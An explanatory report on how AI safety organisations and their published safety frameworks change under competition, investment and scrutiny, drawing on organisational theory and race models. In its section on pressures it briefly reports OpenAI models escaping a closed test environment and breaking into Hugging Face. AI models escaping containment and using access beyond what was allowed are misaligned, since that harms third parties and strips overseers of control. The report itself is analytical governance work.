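# How AI safety organisations change under competition and public scrutiny

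## The organisations, the pressures on them, and what it means to adapt

AI safety organisations are those that name reducing severe risks from artificial intelligence as one of their main purposes. These risks include people using AI to build biological weapons or attack computer networks, and humans losing control of AI systems that act on their own. Some of these organisations do research, some give grants, some belong to governments, and a few build the world's most capable AI systems. Since 2015, many of the prominent ones have changed course by rewriting promises, taking new legal forms, reorganising teams or publishing less. Their leaders tend to explain such changes as lessons from experience, while critics, including some former staff, see the organisations as giving way to competitors and investors. It matters which side is right because legislators have begun to build on the promises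 these organisations make.

### Four kinds of organisation

The largest are the frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Three of them profess a safety mission. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes its charter, which sets the goal that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity and defines such intelligence as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Seven OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left to found Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former employees say the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leadership did not take safety seriously enough; some add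 that personal conflict with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, played a part. Google DeepMind grew out of a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014.

Non-profits work on the same risks without selling AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, founded in 2000, is among the oldest, and for most of its history it did mathematical research on how to keep a very capable AI system under control. Funders pay for much of this work, and the best known is Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until late 2025), which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Public institutes are the newest kind of organisation. The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models and advise ministers, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

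People, money and access flow between the four organisations. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan, and the UK institute depends on developers to let it test models before release. A change of direction at one organisation therefore tends to affect the others.

### Where the pressure comes from

The most constant pressure on a developer is a rival's next release. A company that spends three more months on testing may lose customers and staff to one that does not. Felstead, following Amanda Askell and her co-authors, describes this as a collective action problem in which every company would be better off if all were careful, yet each believes that it gains by defecting. OpenAI gives an unusual answer in its charter, where it promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial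 general intelligence before it does. Companies could also make agreements with each other, but Felstead points out that competitors who coordinate may fear antitrust action even where the law would allow their plans.

Whether rivalry always lowers standards is disputed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued for what he calls a "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, job candidates choose it for that reason and tell the firms they turned down, and those firms then take an interest in the practice. Amodei concedes a tension, because the effect is stronger for a leading company, but a leading company also speeds up the field. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman also defended competition, writing that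 it drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. Both companies have an obvious interest in these arguments, but the arguments may still be right.

AI developers also need investors, who expect a return, because training frontier models costs more than donors can give. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The company is a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Few such corporations trade on a stock exchange, and those that do are far smaller, so the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) describes the company as entering uncharted territory.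 Eleven days after the listing, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model, and its shares rose by about 7 per cent at the opening, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This is an early sign against the usual fear that shareholders will punish delays, but one morning's trading is little evidence of how they would react to a delay of a year.

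For non-profits, the financial pressure comes instead from the risk of losing their funding. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the Future Fund shut down too. It had become a major source of AI safety grants within months of its launch.

Accidents and scandals change organisations faster. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped the company's closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. A resignation can have a similar effect. After the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, Amodei answered with an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, according to the Los Angeles Times.

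Governments can put pressure on these organisations by turning hostile to AI safety as a whole, as when the US Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute in June 2025. They can also regulate, which may push a developer to promise more or to make its promises vaguer.

These pressures usually come together. On the day of Anthropic's listing, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on AI systems that build their own successors. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that the company was not a safe AI laboratory. Nolan mentions both events alongside the delay of 30 November, which Amodei called proactive and not a response to any incident. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each event influenced the delay.

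### What can change

An organisation under pressure can change its priorities, meaning what its people spend their time on. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens already transferred. An organisation can also reorganise its teams or change its legal structure, as OpenAI did when it added a for-profit arm. It can become more or less open. OpenAI described its early models in detail but withheld the size and design of GPT-4 in 2023.

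Changes to written commitments are the easiest to study, because old versions survive. The most important commitments are safety frameworks, a developer's published policies on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that published one after a 2024 summit of governments and companies in Seoul. It describes the core of a good framework as an if-then rule, in which the developer names a measurable sign of danger and promises that protections of a stated strength will be in place if a model shows it. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "Critical" level for cyberattack ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that the company's Astra model had reached that level, because with the right tools it could find and exploit previously unknown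 flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The designation obliged OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards.

Most of the argument about these documents concerns two kinds of provision. A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or release if the required safeguards are not in place. A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards in response to rivals, or makes stronger safeguards depend on what rivals do. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies measure their risk against one another's, they could all lower their standards together.

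The frameworks began as voluntary documents but now have some legal force. Developers can show compliance with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. A Californian law, SB-53, requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The risk of fines gives a company a reason to keep its promises, but also a reason to make fewer precise ones.

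### Adaptability, learning, drift and decoupling

In this report, adaptability means the ability to notice that an approach is failing, change it for that reason, and reverse the change if it was a mistake. Revising a policy every few months does not by itself make an organisation adaptable, since the organisation may only be yielding to pressure.

Learning is a change made because of evidence about what works or what is dangerous. It can also happen under outside pressure, as when a break-in embarrasses a company but gives it evidence about its defences. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company concluded after the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on closed test environments alone, and it now monitors its frontier models across most of their uses.

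Drift is a series of small changes that together move an organisation away from its stated purpose. It is hard to spot while it is happening because each change is defensible on its own.

Decoupling means keeping a formal rule or body on display while making decisions without regard to it. A dispute from August 2026 shows why outsiders struggle to detect it. The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) gives both versions. If a company's framework assigned duties to a group that no longer worked as a team, that would be decoupling, but outsiders could not tell by reading the framework.

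### Why the same edit can be learning or surrender

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished the latest round of tests three days late. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months.

Anthropic (2026), on its page recording the policy's history, says the extra days let its staff improve their elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance so that a low score reflects a lack of ability and not a poor test. It argues that a longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. This is sensible, because a hurried test can miss the ability it is meant to find. But a sceptic can read the same sentence in the policy as the company missing a deadline by three days and then giving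 itself three more months, in a field where models improve quickly and half a year without testing is a long time.

Any policy that its owner can easily revise is a weak constraint, because the owner can change it just when it starts to hurt, but a policy that is hard to revise cannot take account of new evidence and may hold people to a mistake. The same 2024 revision changed a rule that the science could not yet support. The first policy had called for a safety margin covering a sixfold increase in scale, and Anthropic found that nobody on its staff could predict with confidence whether a model met it.

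### Four questions to put to any change

No test separates the two cases cleanly, but it helps to ask what evidence preceded the change, who decided on it, whether the organisation disclosed it, and whether it could be reversed.

Evidence that arrives before a change is worth more than a rationale written afterwards. The evidence for Anthropic's longer test interval was limited to one late round and the staff's own judgement that the delay had improved the results. The timing of a change also matters. Stelling and colleagues note that a weaker text is especially hard to interpret when it appears close to a high-stakes release. OpenAI was in roughly that position in August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its framework just as Astra neared the Critical level. Two weeks later OpenAI gave Astra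 the Critical label, which counts against the suspicion that the company wanted to avoid it.

The question of who decided is whether anyone without a stake in the next release could have refused. At Anthropic, the board approves changes to the policy and consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but Stelling and colleagues found that the leadership can decide without it. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. On paper these are real checks, but all of them are inside the organisation or close to it.

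Disclosure is the easiest of the four to verify. Anthropic reported its own late tests, and for most later versions of its policy it has published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every textual difference. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) also archives former safety goals with their dates and outcomes. By contrast, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed in February 2025 to let outsiders test its safeguards, but the August 2025 version of its policy no longer included that commitment, and Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification. Disclosure lets other people debate a change, though it doesn't make the change wise.

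How easily a change can be reversed depends most on the kind of change. Anthropic could return to three-month testing, although in its account it names no finding that would make it do so. Its November 2026 delay is even easier to undo. The company moved early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It can reverse that decision by starting the training. A stock-market listing is harder to reverse, because thousands of new owners acquire rights that the company cannot take back by editing a document. Organisations should have stronger evidence before they make changes that are harder to reverse.

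### Turning points, 2015 to November 2026

| Date | Organisation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | OpenAI | Its founders launch it as a non-profit |
| March 2019 | OpenAI | It creates a subsidiary that can pay investors a capped profit |
| 2021 | Anthropic | Seven former OpenAI employees found the company |
| November 2022 | FTX Future Fund | The fund collapses with the exchange behind it |
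| September 2023 | Anthropic | It publishes the first Responsible Scaling Policy |
| November 2023 | OpenAI | The board dismisses Sam Altman, who returns within days |
| January 2024 | MIRI | It announces a turn from technical research towards policy and public communication |
| May 2024 | Frontier developers | Companies promise in Seoul to publish safety frameworks |
| February 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | The government replaces "Safety" with "Security" in its name |
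| October 2025 | OpenAI | It turns its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Version 3.0 of its policy drops the unilateral pause commitment |
| July–August 2026 | OpenAI | Its models break into Hugging Face, and it pauses frontier training |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | It lists its shares, then delays its next model by at least six weeks |

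## What theory predicts about organisations under pressure

The four questions about evidence, decision-makers, disclosure and reversal are easier to use with some idea of what to expect. Sociologists, management scholars and economists studied organisations under pressure long before AI companies existed, and their theories differ on which promises an organisation will change. Some predict that organisations will change too little, others that standards will slip without anyone intending it, and one that well-informed people will lower standards on purpose.

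### Holding on to the familiar

Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed the idea of threat rigidity in 1981. They defined a threat as an external event or circumstance that people expect to harm their vital interests, according to Amabile and Conti (1999), who used the idea to study a company that was cutting jobs. Staw and his co-authors argued that people under threat take in less information and fall back on what they already know, while control passes to fewer people at the top. The organisation then holds more firmly to what it has always done. This can work well if the danger is familiar, but *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009), a conference paper on emergency response, warns that it can do harm in a new or very large crisis, which calls for flexibility.

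If threat-rigidity theory holds for AI developers, a company shaken by a scandal or a rival's success would leave most of its safety framework unchanged, let fewer people approve exceptions and tell outsiders less. OpenAI's reaction to the Hugging Face break-in fits this prediction poorly, because the company publicly gave up relying on closed test environments alone. But one case cannot refute the theory, partly because the theory's scope is unclear. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research on threat rigidity, concludes that scholars still need to clarify which threats produce rigid responses and when.

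Prospect theory, from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, suggests the opposite, because it holds that people who face a loss tend to gamble to avoid it. George and colleagues (2006) combined the two theories to explain how leaders respond when their organisation's legitimacy is at stake. A threatened developer might therefore cling to its rules or take a bold risk, so an observer who accepts either outcome as confirmation has not tested the combined theory.

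In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), Michael Hannan and John Freeman explain why organisations can be rigid even when nothing threatens them. Customers, investors and regulators prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. Fixed routines make this possible, but they also make change difficult, so the organisations that survive tend to be slow to change. Hannan and Freeman distinguish the core of an organisation, such as its stated goals, form of authority and main technology, from its periphery. Changing the core is dangerous because staff have to learn new roles and outsiders have to learn to trust the organisation again. Organisations also become more resistant to change as they get older and larger.

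The theory therefore predicts that a developer will edit the details of its safety framework often and its mission or legal form rarely. It also predicts that young companies will find deep changes easier. OpenAI fits this, having added a for-profit arm little more than three years after its founding. MIRI fits less easily because it was over twenty years old when it turned away from technical research, although it was also small. Hannan and Freeman measure an organisation's inertia relative to how fast its environment changes, so even a company that rewrites its framework twice a year may count as inert if the technology changes faster.

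March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, explains how an organisation can learn constantly and still become worse at adapting. Exploitation means refining what already works, and exploration means searching for something new. The benefits of refining come soon and are easy to see, while those of searching are late and uncertain. An organisation that repeats whatever has brought good results will therefore do more and more refining. For an AI developer, exploitation might mean running its existing tests for dangerous abilities faster, and exploration might mean looking for dangers that nobody has a test for.

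March illustrated the problem with a simulation in which 50 people held beliefs about 30 facts, and the organisation had its own official beliefs about them. People gradually adopted the official beliefs, and the organisation copied those people who knew more than it did. When people adopted the official beliefs quickly, everyone agreed sooner but the organisation usually ended up knowing less, because it could learn only from those who still disagreed. March then gave each fact a 2 per cent chance of changing in every period. With a fixed staff, the organisation's accuracy rose and then fell to the level of guesswork. Replacing about 10 per cent of the staff each period prevented the decline, even though the newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced.

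March's simulation gives a reason to look at who replaces departing staff, although it uses invented facts and cannot show how any real laboratory learns. March notes that turnover helps much less if the newcomers already share the organisation's beliefs. Organisations that recruit mostly from one community, as Anthropic did in its early years, may have this problem.

### Rules for show and warnings that lose their force

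In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal rules because outsiders expect to see them. These rules bring trust and money but can get in the way of daily work. An organisation can keep the benefits without disrupting its work by keeping the rules on paper, letting staff work differently in practice, and avoiding inspections that would reveal the gap. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. Kroll, Smart and colleagues describe a similar hazard in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from industrial disasters. They describe staff who carry out risk management as an end in itself and lose sight of whether it reduces any risk. An AI developer that behaved like this would not need to weaken its safety framework, and could even make the text stricter while ignoring it in release decisions.

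The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied NASA, offers an explanation that involves no pretence. She uses the term "structural secrecy" for cases where the division of labour and the chain of reporting keep safety information from decision-makers. For example, an engineer may write down a concern, a manager may shorten it, and a director may read one reassuring line. From outside, this looks the same as decoupling. Telling them apart requires evidence of what the decision-makers knew, which policy texts rarely contain.

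Vaughan's best-known idea is the normalization of deviance, from *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People break a safety norm slightly and nothing bad happens, so they come to see the breach as normal and later break the norm a little more. They sincerely believe the practice is safe and are not hiding anything, so drift can happen even in an organisation full of competent and careful people.

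Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply this idea to AI laboratories. They look for four mechanisms:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, until those who urge caution have to prove their case.
- False assurance from prior success leads people to treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- Structural secrecy keeps warnings from those with the authority to act.
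- Independent oversight erodes as regulators and the companies they regulate grow closer.

Their main example of the first two is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its seven astronauts. Engineers had recorded erosion in the rubber O-rings that sealed its booster rockets, but they and their managers took each safe return as evidence that the shuttle could fly again. The night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that the seals could fail in the cold. NASA had fallen behind schedule, and the burden of proof had shifted to those who thought a launch was unsafe.

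Barkett and colleagues use the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to illustrate structural secrecy. Operators there had long dealt with small faults informally and seldom reported them. When a relief valve stuck open, they could not tell from their instruments what was happening in the reactor. Information that would have helped existed elsewhere in the system but had never reached them.

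The third case is Boeing's 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after software pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data. Boeing had expanded the software's authority during development and let it depend on a single sensor. The case combined weak oversight with false assurance. Boeing employees acting for the US aviation regulator did much of the certification work themselves. Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing cited the software's good record on a military tanker as sufficient evidence, although the system on the new aircraft had important differences.

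The comparison with AI is most convincing on oversight. Developers write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean, much as Boeing's staff certified Boeing's aircraft. The evidence for structural secrecy is thinner, because it comes largely from researchers who resigned in public. Barkett and colleagues also claim that people who argue for caution now carry the burden of proof, as they did at NASA. In a single counterexample two months later, Anthropic delayed its next model and said no incident had prompted the delay.

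A more serious difficulty is that all three organisations failed. Other organisations may have had the same four mechanisms without suffering a disaster, but a study of disasters leaves them out. Barkett and colleagues say they chose the cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and acknowledge that the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalized deviance in all five industries it examined, including aviation, healthcare and rail. This shows that the pattern is widespread, but if it occurs almost everywhere and disasters remain rare, finding it at an AI laboratory is little help in judging how close that laboratory is to a disaster.

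Barkett and colleagues concede that resignations and revised safety policies are consistent with learning as well as normalization. In the partial test they propose, learning should follow new safety information and make thresholds stronger or more precise, while normalization should follow competitive events and make the wording more permissive. Timing is useful evidence, although incidents and rival releases can fall in the same weeks. Wording is less reliable because evidence sometimes justifies a looser rule. When Anthropic dropped a safety margin that its staff could not measure, its policy became more permissive for a reason that had little to do with rivals.

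### A race in which everybody calculates correctly

Safety can fall even without poor information or slipping habits. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) describe teams that understand the danger, calculate their interests correctly and still take large risks.

Each team in the model has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, the risk of disaster is 30 per cent, whatever safety levels the losing teams chose.

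A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that all capabilities are public and that the leading team is ahead of the next by a lead of Δ. The leader would like to be as safe as possible, as long as it still wins. Its choice follows in four steps:

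1. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ.
2. By overtaking, the second team wins the race at that lower safety level, so its expected payoff is at most s − Δ.
3. By staying behind, it gets (1 − e) × s, because the leader succeeds with probability s and the second team values that success at 1 − e.
4. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e.

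The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps its rival from overtaking. The paper gives this level as the lead divided by enmity, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. The second team could overtake with a safety level just below 0.2, which would be worth about 0.2. Staying behind is also worth 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4), so the team gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader had chosen 0.5, the second team could have won with a safety level of almost 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by staying behind.

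At the same level of enmity, a lead of 0.5 would let the leader take full precautions, while two equally capable teams would take none. A leader that set its precautions by the size of its lead would relax them whenever a rival caught up, even if it had learned nothing new about the danger, and restore them when it pulled ahead. A competitor clause is a written rule of this kind.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is random. If capabilities range from 0 to 0.5 and enmity is at its maximum, their formulas give two teams a 75 per cent risk of disaster when no team knows any capability, including its own, and about 83 per cent when all capabilities are public. With five teams, the figures are 90 and about 92 per cent. More teams make a close race more likely, and when capabilities are public, the leader knows how close the race is.

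### How well the assumptions hold

In the model, only the winner receives the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) relaxes this assumption by letting teams promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profit to good causes. Teams mind losing less if the winner donates to causes they also value, so enmity falls. Suppose each team pledges half the prize and considers a donation only 20 per cent as bad as a disaster. In the example above, effective enmity would fall from 0.5 to about 0.28, and the leader's safety would rise from 0.4 to 0.72. Both teams would be better off despite the donation, because a disaster that destroys the prize becomes less likely.

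The model also assumes that any increase in safety slows a team down. In an online discussion of the paper, *ai arms race*, one reader objected that a system may need to be safe in some respects to work well at all. Dario Amodei's "Race to the Top" also implies that good practice can make a company faster, by attracting staff. If safety slowed the teams only half as much as the model assumes, the same lead would support a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4, and if it did not slow them at all, every team would choose full safety. The model's pessimistic conclusion thus depends heavily on how much safety slows development, which nobody has measured. The slowdown probably differs between safeguards, because a filter that blocks dangerous requests may add little development time while a pause in training adds a lot.

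Armstrong and colleagues also leave out regulators and customers. Felstead notes that companies may have a profit motive for safety if the market demands it or they fear costly regulation. *To regulate or not (2019)* includes this motive in a race with many rounds, in which developers share income from the products they sell along the way. A developer that skips precautions works faster and takes a larger share, but it earns nothing in any round when others find out.

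For example, two developers might share a market worth 1 per round, with precautions costing each of them 0.1. If both are careful, each earns 0.4. If one skips precautions and works one and a half times as fast, it earns 0.6 if nobody notices and nothing if someone does. Skipping precautions then pays only if the chance of discovery is below one in three. This example leaves out the prize at the end of the race, which would make the temptation stronger. Still, it shows why inspections and informed customers can change a developer's behaviour without changing its values.

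The original race also happens only once, whereas real companies can react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a full pause to an all-out race, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

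Suppose that racing would raise both firms' profits by 20 per cent a year and that keeping pace with safety research would raise them by 10 per cent. Two equally advanced firms would then earn more by racing indefinitely only if the effective yearly risk of disaster was below about 10 per cent. This threshold is high because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits, not the harm to everyone else.

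Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low and that permanent racing is no longer stable when it is high. Between these extremes, both racing and restraint are stable, so each firm does what it expects the other to do. A company in this middle range might abandon a safeguard only because it no longer trusts a rival to show restraint. It could also hold back without a formal agreement, because it knows that abandoning restraint would set off a race that hurts both firms.

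Openness seems to have opposite effects in the two models. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, while Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide their latest models. The results differ because a team in a single race can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up, while a firm in a continuing race can also use it to notice and respond when a rival stops holding back. AI developers release new models every few months, so their situation is closer to the continuing race.

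Both models assume that decision-makers calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave by pairing participants in a game of at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately but increased the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

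The researchers' two preregistered predictions failed. Participants were no more careful at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 participants. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose the unsafe option just after their opponent had. Players who were behind also took more risks than those who were ahead, but this result was statistically weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included.

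These findings are exploratory and come from a game in which carelessness endangered only the careless player. They still suggest looking at companies that have fallen behind, not only at the leader. March gives a reason trailing companies might gamble. When many compete and only first place counts, an erratic performer can have a better chance of winning than one with a higher average.

### Why a company might tie its own hands

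In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that one side in a conflict can gain by giving up options, provided the other side can see that it has done so. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has less reason to expect an attack to drive it away.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why good intentions are a poor substitute for such a constraint. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences there. But once people have built houses, the government's best choice is to protect them. Everyone knows this in advance, so people build and the government pays. It makes the best choice at each moment and ends up with a worse result than if it had been unable to change its mind.

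The payoffs in the race model allow a similar calculation for AI. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5, a lead of only 0.1 separates them, and neither has made a promise, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2. The risk of disaster is then 80 per cent, and the leader's expected payoff is 0.2. If the leader instead binds itself to full safety, the second team overtakes it with a safety level of almost 0.9, and the risk falls to about 10 per cent. Although the leader loses, its expected payoff rises to about 0.45, because it places some value on its rival's success and a disaster has become unlikely.

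The leader will be tempted to break this promise. Once the second team has settled on almost 0.9, the leader could lower its own safety from 1 to just below 1 and win, with hardly any added danger. But a rival that expects this will cut its own safety further, and the leader must follow. A series of small cuts, each sensible at the time, brings both teams back to 0.2. The promise is worth keeping because its benefit comes from how the rival acts when it believes the leader. That benefit is much smaller if the leader can revise the promise at will.

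A leader does not always benefit from binding itself. If enmity is at its maximum, the leader gets nothing from a rival's success and has no reason to give up the race. The calculation also assumes that the rival cares about safety for its own sake, and a reckless rival might choose far less than 0.9. When Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment, it similarly argued that a company that pauses alone may leave the field to less careful ones.

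A promise can reduce this danger by taking effect only if rivals join. Bova and colleagues suggest a donation pledge that binds a firm only once all its competitors have signed. They also find that firms which sign before anyone knows who will lead would rarely want to withdraw afterwards. Enforcement remains an unsolved problem, since the winner of such a race might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to success, but OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival met that description.

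A binding promise can also turn out to be a mistake, as with a rule that nobody knows how to apply. To allow for this, a company can state in advance which findings would release it from the promise, and let someone outside the company judge whether those conditions have been met. It can then change course in response to evidence about danger, but not just because it is impatient. If a promise has neither a penalty nor such conditions, Kydland and Prescott's argument implies that the company will weaken it when it becomes hard to keep, for reasons that will seem good at the time.

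### The predictions compared

Most of these theorists never wrote about published safety policies, so many of the entries on disclosure and reversibility are inferences from their arguments. The last row covers learning, for comparison.

| Theory | Direction of change | Disclosure | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat rigidity | Familiar rules stay, and fewer people control decisions | Falls during the threat | Control may spread again once the threat passes |
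| Exploration and exploitation | Existing methods improve while the search for new ones shrinks | Improvements are visible, but neglected searches leave no record | Harder with time, as people who think differently leave or conform |
| Structural inertia | Details change often, mission and legal form rarely | Changes to the core are hard to hide | Low for the core, high for details |
| Decoupling | The text stays or becomes stricter while practice departs from it | The rule is public, the practice is not | Easy on paper, but only inspection reveals the need |
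| Structural secrecy | No fixed direction, as decisions miss known risks | Poor, without any intention to hide | Possible once the information reaches those who decide |
| Normalization of deviance | Standards loosen after each uneventful release | Staff may report changes openly, because they seem normal | Low until an accident |
| Single race | Safeguards weaken as the leader's advantage shrinks | No prediction, though knowing rivals' capabilities usually adds risk | High, if the leader pulls ahead again |
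| Continuing race | Restraint or racing, depending on the risk and on expectations | Restraint is easier when capabilities are visible | High for pauses, but a return to restraint requires trust |
| Advance commitment | Promises without penalties weaken when they become costly | A promise must be public to influence rivals | Low by design if binding, high if not |
| Learning | Stricter or looser, according to the evidence | The organisation can show evidence that came before the change | High, if new evidence points the other way |

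## Comparing successive versions of published safety policies

Most of these theories make predictions about how a company's written promises will change. Anyone can check these predictions by comparing old and new versions of the company's safety framework. The work is slow because a framework may contain seventy separate promises, and one revision can change most of them. Two studies have attempted this comparison, and they count different things.

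### Twelve frameworks scored, two of them twice

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of all twelve developers on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, decides how much risk to accept, reduces risk and governs the whole process. A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion it never mentions and 100 per cent on one it meets in full, and firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider".

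In SaferAI's study of companies' safety frameworks, Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20, xAI 16, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18. A company that copied its peers' best provision on every criterion would score 54. SaferAI deliberately chose a demanding standard and points out that AI risk management is young, so the scores show how far companies are from mature industries, not whether they pass or fail. SaferAI also discloses that it helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

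Each score applies to one version of a policy, and Anthropic has since replaced the version that scored 34 per cent. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the scoring, so the researchers could see how each revision affected the scores. All the changes the researchers list lowered scores.

xAI's draft framework of February 2025 described what the company "would" do, while the August version mostly described what it "may" do. In the draft, xAI promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, but in the later version it says only that it may notify them. It also dropped its promise of outside testing and its specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests. The company could answer that the draft was not binding, but for six months it was the only version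 outsiders had.

Google DeepMind's changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 were less stark. In version 2.0, the company said it would keep updating its safety cases, the documents in which it argues from evidence that a model is safe enough. In version 3.0, it said it may update them if it considers this necessary. Version 2.0 named three internal councils with a role in decisions, while version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function". A threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research described progress at, for example, twice the rate of 2020 to 2024 in version 2.0, but version 3.0 compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no figures.

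None of this proves that either company became less careful. As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a company may tighten its practice while simplifying its public document, or may have learned that an early promise was badly designed. They object that without a change log that gives reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether a change adapts the policy or weakens it. They cite version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as evidence that a company can do better, because Anthropic published a long explanation when it dropped its unilateral pause commitment. But even a long explanation may leave out most of what changed, and nobody had measured how much such explanations omit.

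### From a sentence to a rate

For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), working at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks and everything each company had published to explain a revision. Seven of the twelve had revised their framework at least once, which gave nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Companies explained six of these revisions with an itemised list and four with prose, usually an announcement on their website. Anthropic published redlines for five. xAI made the remaining four revisions and published no explanation for them.

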